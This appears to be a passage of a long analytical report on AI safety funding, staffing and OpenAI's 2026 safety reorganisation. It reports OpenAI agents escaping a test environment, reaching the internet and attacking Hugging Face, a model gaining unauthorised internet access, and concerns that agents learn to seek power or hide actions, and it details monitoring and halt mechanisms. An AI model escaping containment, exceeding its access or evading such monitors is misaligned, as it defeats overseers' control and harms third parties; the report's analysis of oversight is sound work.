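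The genealogy's count of philanthropic money is also badly incomplete. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is $519 million over two years, while the genealogy lists about $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, more than all the government money in the genealogy. Governments may have given more than philanthropy in 2023, but on these figures philanthropy was ahead again by 2025 at the latest.

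A single funder's total depends heavily on what counts as safety. For 2024, the foundation's grants database lists about $28 million for technical safety. The foundation's own earlier figure was about $50 million, and its new figure, which includes security and fieldbuilding, is $168 million. Someone comparing the first figure with the last could mistake the sixfold difference for growth, although both are for the same year.

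Most of the separate funding for AI safety has come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A tally of AI safety funders from the summer of 2026 estimates that it supplied about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the main private funders gave in 2025. The foundation has begun to bring in other donors, and it directed over $200 million from them across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

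### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

A donor concerned with AI safety can also end up funding capabilities research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on AI capabilities. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

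Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from the research it funded. The foundation thought AI might transform society within 20 years. If so, OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A leading laboratory could also make safety research more respectable and give people careers in it. Researchers make the same argument for working at the frontier.

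Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was very large for the field. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as bigger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Seven months later, the foundation recommended an eighth as much for MIRI, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). Open Philanthropy's yearly total for technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. Spending doubled even without the OpenAI grant, but most of the money counted as safety funding in 2017 went to a company building AI.

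Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its real benefit was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. The two organisations were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

It is hard to tell whether the grant sped up AI. One participant in a later online discussion, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would almost certainly still have got started, and would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner. Another replied that ambitious AI experiments depend partly on luck, so extra money buys extra attempts. That is true, but $30 million was a modest addition, since OpenAI's original backers had promised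 up to $1 billion.

The grant's benefit is no easier to establish. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The participant who had talked to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board, but that it was hard to say what would have happened without him. The grant bought access to the board, but nobody has shown what that access achieved.

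### How RLHF outgrew the field

The genealogy's paper counts show what happened to RLHF after ChatGPT:

| Papers on arXiv | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and related methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety, each paper counted once | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

RLHF papers increased 71-fold in four years, while the safety papers in the last row increased 11-fold. New vocabulary probably explains some of the difference, because the RLHF search included direct preference optimisation, a popular method introduced in 2023 that trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Even so, RLHF became a standard part of building language models, and most people who work on it now have no particular connection to the safety community.

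Reward modelling, the line of work that became RLHF, has no events in the genealogy after 2017 and no grants of its own. It became standard across the industry soon afterwards, but a reader who looked only at safety events and safety grants would think work on it had stopped.

This kind of absorption distorts any comparison between the two fields. Once people stop calling a successful method "safety research", safety's share of papers falls even though researchers are doing the same work. If they keep the label, safety's share rises with every paper that uses RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant. Critics of RLHF could cite that growth as evidence that safety research turned into capabilities research, and its defenders could cite it as evidence that developers adopted a safety technique.

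### How many people work on safety

The 2023 comparison of 300 safety researchers with 100,000 people in machine learning is out of date, and the larger figure was a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one conference. A follow-up to the estimate of 300 found about 620 people in technical safety in September 2025 and another 489 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

These are counts of people at organisations known for safety. The person who made them found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers soon pointed out errors in both directions. A reader at CHAI thought its count should be about 18, not 10, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. Another, at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

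More recently, Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 safety staff at four companies with more than 11,000 employees between them. About 200 were at OpenAI, where the September 2025 count had 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people in governance. OpenAI could hardly have hired 175 safety staff in six months unnoticed, so most of the gap must come from differences in who was counted. People who stop users from misusing ChatGPT, for instance, may count as safety staff but not as alignment researchers.

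The choice of comparison group changes the result just as much:

| What people compared | Safety's share |
|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers with all machine learning researchers, 2023 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's scalable alignment team with all its staff, 2023 | about 2% |
| Safety staff with all staff at four companies, March 2026 | 3.4% |
| Safety work with all of Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | about 6% |

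The first figure is so low partly because, as Ngo pointed out, most machine learning research has little bearing on AGI, so the share didn't really rise twentyfold in three years. A company's total staff is also a poor baseline, because it includes salespeople. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where most counts of AI workers combine jobs that need very different skills.

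Computing power may be the best single measure, because it is expensive and both kinds of research need it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide it between the two. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic's first estimate covers only 13–20 July, and the company decided what counted as safety. One week could easily be unusual, since a single large training run would lower safety's share.

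A small share of a frontier company's computing power can still be worth a lot of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on research, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 6% share for safety would be worth $300 million a quarter. Anthropic would then be spending about as much on computing for safety as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the whole field this year.

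### What companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke compared how much of three companies' published work was about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke suggested that people might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally on their current output.

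The comments give good reasons to doubt this. Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site that Finke hadn't included. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. And all three companies keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret, which makes them look more committed to safety than they are. A company with 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects that published all its safety work but only 10 of its capabilities projects would appear to spend half its effort on safety rather than a tenth.

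### Which priorities followed the money

AI control fits the idea that funders shaped research priorities fairly well. Researchers in this field design safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and Redwood had set out a research agenda for control by 2023. The grants came before the agenda, and no company was yet selling anything that depended on the work. But Redwood settled on the topic after it was funded, so Open Philanthropy's influence lay mainly in deciding which researchers had the funding to spend years looking for one.

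Funding training may have given donors even more influence. Newcomers usually start on their mentors' topics, so paying for training tends to spread whatever the mentors already study. Fieldbuilding received $326 million of the $764 million in itemised grants, more than any other category, although that figure includes large government programmes. The most direct evidence would be data on what trainees went on to do, which the genealogy lacks.

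Interpretability is harder to explain by grants. The researcher behind the genealogy compared each topic's papers with the number its funding would predict:

papers ÷ (grant money × the field's average number of papers per dollar)

Interpretability received only $1.04 million in recorded grants, but it produced about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average. Companies paid for much of the work themselves, and investors put $50 million into one interpretability start-up, Goodfire. Access to models probably helped too, since researchers need it to study how a model works inside. In July 2024 DeepMind released a set of interpretability tools for its openly available Gemma models, and the number of papers more than doubled the following year. Many other things changed that year, so the release may explain only a little of the increase.

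Agent foundations, by contrast, received more money than would be expected from its papers and still shrank. MIRI, the main organization working on it, shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Donors had sustained the field for years when few universities or companies would have funded it, but they couldn't make it attractive once researchers had language models to experiment on. Some donors lost interest for the same reason, so funding fell partly because research priorities had changed.

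The genealogy lists about $268 million of investment in safety start-ups, kept separate from grants because investors expect a return. Around four fifths went to companies that mainly protect AI systems from attack, because customers will pay for that protection today and hardly anyone will pay for a theory of how to align a superintelligence.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was close to a natural experiment in losing a donor. Its charitable fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety that year, then abruptly stopped. The number of safety papers still doubled in 2023. Another funder, backed by Jaan Tallinn, raised its giving from $18.1 million to $42.3 million, which more than covered the recorded loss. The field could evidently survive the loss of one medium-sized donor, but losing Coefficient Giving would be much harder to withstand.

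A separate funding base is therefore most useful for explaining why some subjects, including agent foundations, early governance research and AI control, existed before anyone else wanted them. It explains much less about the growth of RLHF or interpretability after language models arrived. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, fall in between. Nonprofits were doing this work by 2022, but most of the $97 million the genealogy lists for it consists of the budgets of new government institutes.

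Funders could test their influence more directly by comparing applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. If the rejected applicants mostly kept working on the same topics with other funding, the grants changed little. If they moved to other subjects or took jobs improving AI products, donors influenced the field's priorities more than a comparison of totals can show.

### Donors who own AI companies

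Coefficient Giving is trying to strengthen the field outside the companies. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier persuaded DeepMind to build large language models. It also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the amount of theoretical work recovers over the next few years, these grants will be an obvious explanation. Coefficient Giving also wants staff at frontier companies to leave and start their own safety projects, and is encouraging the groups it funds to pay higher salaries.

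The hurry is partly because Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors, many of whom will own shares in AI companies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion when the company went public. The promises are voluntary and revocable, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that their value depends on the share price. Much of the money may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes, but 1% of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

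That would leave safety research with plenty of money but less independent funding. A group that campaigned to halt the training of frontier models would be asking some of its donors to support a policy that could wipe out much of their wealth. Those donors might support it anyway, since several of Anthropic's founders worried about AI long before they had a financial stake in it. But researchers who depend on such donors would have a reason to prefer safety work compatible with building more powerful models, even if no donor asked them to.

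## Separate or merged safety teams inside AI companies

Safety and capabilities researchers at a company that trains frontier models share an employer, so how separate they are depends mostly on who manages them. The company can give its safety staff their own budget and a head who reports directly to the chief executive or the board. Or it can merge them into its research division, so that one executive is responsible for both capabilities and safety. OpenAI has tried versions of both since 2023, and more is publicly known about its reorganisations than about those of its rivals.

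### What the reporting line affects

The choice can change what safety staff see, what they can stop, and whom they answer to.

Merging safety and capabilities teams probably helps safety researchers see more of how a model is developed. A safety researcher who works next to the people planning a training run hears about it early and can suggest different data or a different reward before the run begins. A separate safety team may first examine the model a few weeks before launch, when changing it is expensive.

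A company can give the authority to stop a project to either kind of team or to neither. Executives can ignore a separate team that has only a right to advise, while a written rule could let a merged team halt any run. Still, a merged team's staff would find it awkward to halt a project that their own manager has promised to deliver.

The reporting line matters most when people disagree. If the heads of safety and research both report to the chief executive, disputes between them go to the chief executive. If one executive runs both divisions, that executive can settle a dispute without telling anyone higher up, and also influences the pay and promotion of whoever raised the objection.

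### Superalignment and the teams that followed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over those four years, an unusually concrete promise for a safety team. Lawfare describes the pledge more broadly, as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, the computing power it pledged would make up 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

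OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 20 people by late 2023. Most of the company's other safety work was RLHF and similar training, which had an obvious business case. Superalignment worked on problems that would not help sell the next product, so it depended more than other teams did on leaders keeping their promise.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time. The evidence does not establish Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, because every team at an AI company wants more computing power and OpenAI has not published how it divided its supply. But Leike was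 in a position to know what his team asked for and received.

Superalignment's experience therefore counts against separate teams, though the team was never fully separate, because Sutskever was also OpenAI's chief scientist. If a team with a public pledge and a co-founder in charge could not get the resources it wanted, its own name and leaders gave it little protection.

More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had led the team behind ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, said the departures had decimated the group working on AGI safety. He had given up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

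OpenAI had another team, AGI Readiness, that advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, which Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) calls the second dedicated safety team that OpenAI had dissolved in under two years. That count leaves out AGI Readiness. Mission Alignment was a small group that mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so closing it probably changed little about how OpenAI tested its models.

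The team with the most influence over releases was Preparedness, which looked for catastrophic risks in new models. In December 2023 OpenAI published a 27-page framework for this work, with a scorecard that rated each model's risk in several areas. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

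Even this team could not block a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. Safety staff supplied evidence and advice but never had a veto, so a later merger could not remove one.

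### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, according to a Wired report summarised in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new position of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one.

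OpenAI argues that safety is now built into development. The following month, for example, it said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about what they had done, and applying alignment techniques at more stages of training. A team outside research could propose these changes but would need researchers to carry them out. OpenAI has a good case here, because much of alignment today consists of decisions about training.

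Critics reply that a safety team inside the research division cannot veto the division's plans. Glaese's staff can make a model safer during training, but if they conclude that training should stop, they have to persuade an executive who is also responsible for its progress. Even if Glaese is careful, an executive with two goals has to trade one against the other, and people outside the division may see only the result.

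The merger changed this less than it might seem. Leadership could already reject safety recommendations, and staff could formally escalate disagreements through the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. The critics' worry is more serious if every warning must now go through Glaese first than if staff can still bypass her. Judging this requires knowing which disputes actually reach leadership and the board, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

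### Whether Preparedness still exists

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining before its stock-market listing.

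An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The Next Web added this reply to the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

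In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no team now had a full view of the risks. The company's reply partly answers this, because Jain could see all three areas. But one executive with many other duties can't examine a model as closely as a team that meets every week to compare results.

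Comparing specialists' results matters for some risks. A model might be moderately skilled at both cyberattacks and automating AI research, and neither result alone would alarm a specialist. Together, the two skills could let it break out of its test environment and use what it found there. It would help to know whether the specialists still review each model together and write a joint assessment, whatever OpenAI calls this work.

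The timing drew attention because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that month, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. No public evidence connects the attack to either reorganisation. Any weaknesses the attack exposed in OpenAI's research systems had probably built up over a much longer period, while Heidecke still led the safety teams.

### The pauses of August and September

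OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that a merged safety organisation can slow research at least somewhat. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes several halts. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

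According to the same announcement, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools before the attack, so safety staff could not see everything its models did. It monitored internal use by staff and frontier reinforcement learning most closely because it considered them the riskiest work. After the attack, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its less expensive frontier models. On 7 August, after determining that the more powerful Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

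The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If something looks suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine what the model did, the reasoning it wrote out, and the sequence of events around it.
3. The system aims to alert people within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
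4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. Doubt is enough to stop it, so safety staff don't have to show that the model is dangerous. Fortune (2026) describes the last step as an obligation to pause immediately. OpenAI did not explain who decides if the research team thinks an alarm is false and the safety team disagrees. The reporting line would matter in such a dispute.

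OpenAI estimated that monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models under observation. This is a different quantity from the 20% OpenAI had promised Superalignment, which depended on leaders setting computing power aside for research with no immediate use. Monitoring gets computing power because the company won't let certain runs go ahead without it. Such a requirement may be harder to cut than a promise to a team, but it provides resources only for safety work that the current rules demand.

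Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI was putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason. The company also moved safety and alignment projects into its more secure environments before other work. These are small signs that safety research still had some priority after the merger.

OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also cancelled the release of Astra 6.1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. OpenAI released an updated Sol instead, at a fifth of Astra's price, so it still had a product to launch.

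*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its halt to training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals. This disadvantage makes it hard to dismiss the pauses as publicity.

The pauses are weaker evidence about who had the power to order them. In its August account, OpenAI described the pause as the company's decision, without saying who proposed it or whether anyone objected. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly called for the whole industry to slow down, so research leaders may have wanted to pause as much as safety staff did. A merged organisation can stop easily when both sides agree. Stopping is harder when safety staff want to and research leaders don't, and no such case is public.

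OpenAI also imposed both pauses after a failure, when it had evidence that a model had got out or had gained access it should not have had. This shows that the company could react quickly, but not that its safety staff could have prevented the run.

### Rules that don't depend on a manager

OpenAI's later rules address part of this problem by fixing some decisions in advance. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases a goal and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

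*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This lets safety staff object before employees start using a model, whereas a review only before public release would come after much of the danger had arisen. OpenAI's formal process earlier in the year, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was narrower. It covered released models, but internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model might evade oversight.

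OpenAI now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Safety and research staff don't have to debate an automatic stop, so it works the same way whoever manages the safety team. But it works only for events that someone foresaw and could define precisely.

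In all other cases, a person has to order the halt. OpenAI introduced a system for this on 9 November and calls it Control Room on its *Safety* news page. Once someone orders a halt, a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds. The August procedure allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to assess it. The new system shortens only the time between a decision to stop and its effect, not any argument over whether to stop.

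The rules weaken the critics' objection but don't fully answer it. Research leaders would find it harder to ignore a required review than an informal warning. But somebody has to judge whether a safety case is good enough, and OpenAI can rewrite its own rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its safeguards from inside the company, so some of that scrutiny comes from people who don't report to Glaese.

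### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal power over the company's releases and sits outside its research division. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls the company, OpenAI Group, and appoints all of its directors. It oversees safety and security across both organisations. In commitments to the attorney general of California, OpenAI confirmed that the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

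On paper, the committee is more independent than any of OpenAI's safety teams has been, because it doesn't report to a research executive or need the chief executive's agreement. But nine people, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's, which limits that independence. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, belongs only to the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

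It is less clear how much the committee can see. A few directors can't inspect training runs themselves, so they depend on the people they oversee for most of their information. When the Foundation announced a new member in September, one reader asked whether the committee could employ its own safety researchers. With such staff, the committee could check a claim that a model was safe instead of having to decide how far to trust the person making it.

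The power to halt releases may also come too late for the danger that worries many safety researchers most, because a model that automates AI research inside the company can cause trouble before any customer uses it. The committee may be able to require safeguards on internal work too, but the commitment mentions only releases, not training runs. In its account of its August pause, OpenAI doesn't say what part, if any, the committee played.

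The new member was Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee, and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, but will stay out of all model evaluations there and any other work involving OpenAI. The appointment therefore gives OpenAI an expert overseer, but means the government can no longer use his help in testing models.

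Christiano gave the risk from AI as his reason for joining. He thinks AI could soon automate AI research completely, perhaps within several months and perhaps not for several years. Progress could then accelerate until it produced superintelligent systems. Companies also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power or hide what they do. Christiano put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these figures were his personal beliefs rather than the results of a model. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

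He joined because he thought a leading company could still lower the risk considerably by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence that others could check. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify from outside, and did not present his appointment as an endorsement. His reasoning repeats the earlier argument for working at the frontier, but he has a formal power that researchers of Christiano's generation lacked at OpenAI.

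Richard Ngo was disappointed, and wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with less integrity. He thought the field's most important task was to understand how AI companies had captured it. That task requires people willing to speak plainly about those companies, and he expected Christiano's new position to prevent that. Ngo also resigned from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where he considered Christiano the main influence on strategy.

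A detail from the discussion supports Ngo's concern. When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and he did not mention this publicly until a reader asked in 2026. He then explained in detail what had happened, and said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and owned none now. One commenter who had shared the concern found the explanation reasonable. Even so, Christiano's job as a director is to warn of danger, and he had not volunteered that he signed an agreement that discouraged people from doing so.

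Another reader saw merit in dividing the work, with some people giving up their public voice to join powerful institutions while others stay independent. This works only if the insiders can achieve something in private. Outsiders will find that hard to judge, because a committee that quietly persuades executives looks much like one that achieves nothing.

### Robinson's resignation and three dismissals

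A few weeks later David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety staff and argued that the problem went deeper than rules. In three and a half years at the company, he had led its work on transparency about safety, helped write its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. His essay in The Atlantic on 3 October said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

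OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the systems' abilities. Robinson wanted the company to copy nuclear power plants, where careful planning and layers of backup stop a single human mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Roel Dobbe had made a similar case for learning from older safety engineering.

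Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objected to the pace, saying the company sprinted from one launch to the next. If he is right, moving the safety team to another part of the company would not help much, because an independent team would face the same launch dates.

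OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses in August and September support this, but they also fit Robinson's description, since in both cases the company found a problem and then improved its safeguards. Refusing to start a run because the safeguards were not ready would be better evidence against his description. OpenAI's decision to keep its largest run on hold comes closest to this, but it came after the Hugging Face attack.

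Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. It did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and press reports said at least two had worked on safety and alignment. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company's statement that an investigation had confirmed they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Some of this involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

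All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissals, and many other employees had spoken just as openly, so the posts don't show that it dismissed anyone for criticising it.

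Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left in July, thought the company had disclosed too little. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes his view that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled matters a great deal. If they passed on details of how to train a better model, most companies would have dismissed them. If they gave an evaluator evidence it needed about a risk, the dismissals could discourage others from helping outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't show which description is closer to what happened.

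### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also combined some safety responsibilities with research leadership. The policy documents below are earlier versions, but they show in some detail how each company first divided the decisions.

| Company and policy | Who decided | Who reviewed or oversaw the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
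| Anthropic, October 2024 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Depending on the case, other councils at DeepMind or Google |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve relevant decisions about training and release. Staff could report possible breaches to the officer, anonymously if they wished. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the role in October 2024. He therefore had leading roles in both science and safety policy, much as Glaese now does at OpenAI, though his safety role gave him explicit authority over decisions.

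If a model reached one of the danger thresholds in Google DeepMind's policy, a governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the company made the model generally available. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. DeepMind belongs to a much larger company, so a decision can also go to people at Google who have no part in building the model. Those people might be more independent, or they might just be less well informed.

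METR compares AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and warns that each takes a distinct approach despite the similarities. A written policy also can't show how often a company does what its safety staff want.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That could be true, or Anthropic could have been more willing than OpenAI to tolerate the same risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported security incidents involving their models after July. Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and left in February 2026. Incidents and resignations have occurred under several ways of organising safety teams, so counting them won't show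 which is better.

### Records that would separate structure from everything else

No one can isolate the effect of the merger at OpenAI because too much else changed at about the same time. The company's models became far better at cyberattacks, its agents attacked another company, its head of safety left, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Any of these could have made OpenAI more or less cautious, whoever managed the safety team. Without the merger, OpenAI might have paused for longer, or not at all.

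The most helpful record would be a company log of objections from safety staff, listing when each was raised, what the person asked for, who decided, and how long the work stopped. Comparing entries from before and after July 2026 would show whether fewer disputes reached people outside research, and whether safety staff won less often when research leaders disagreed with them.

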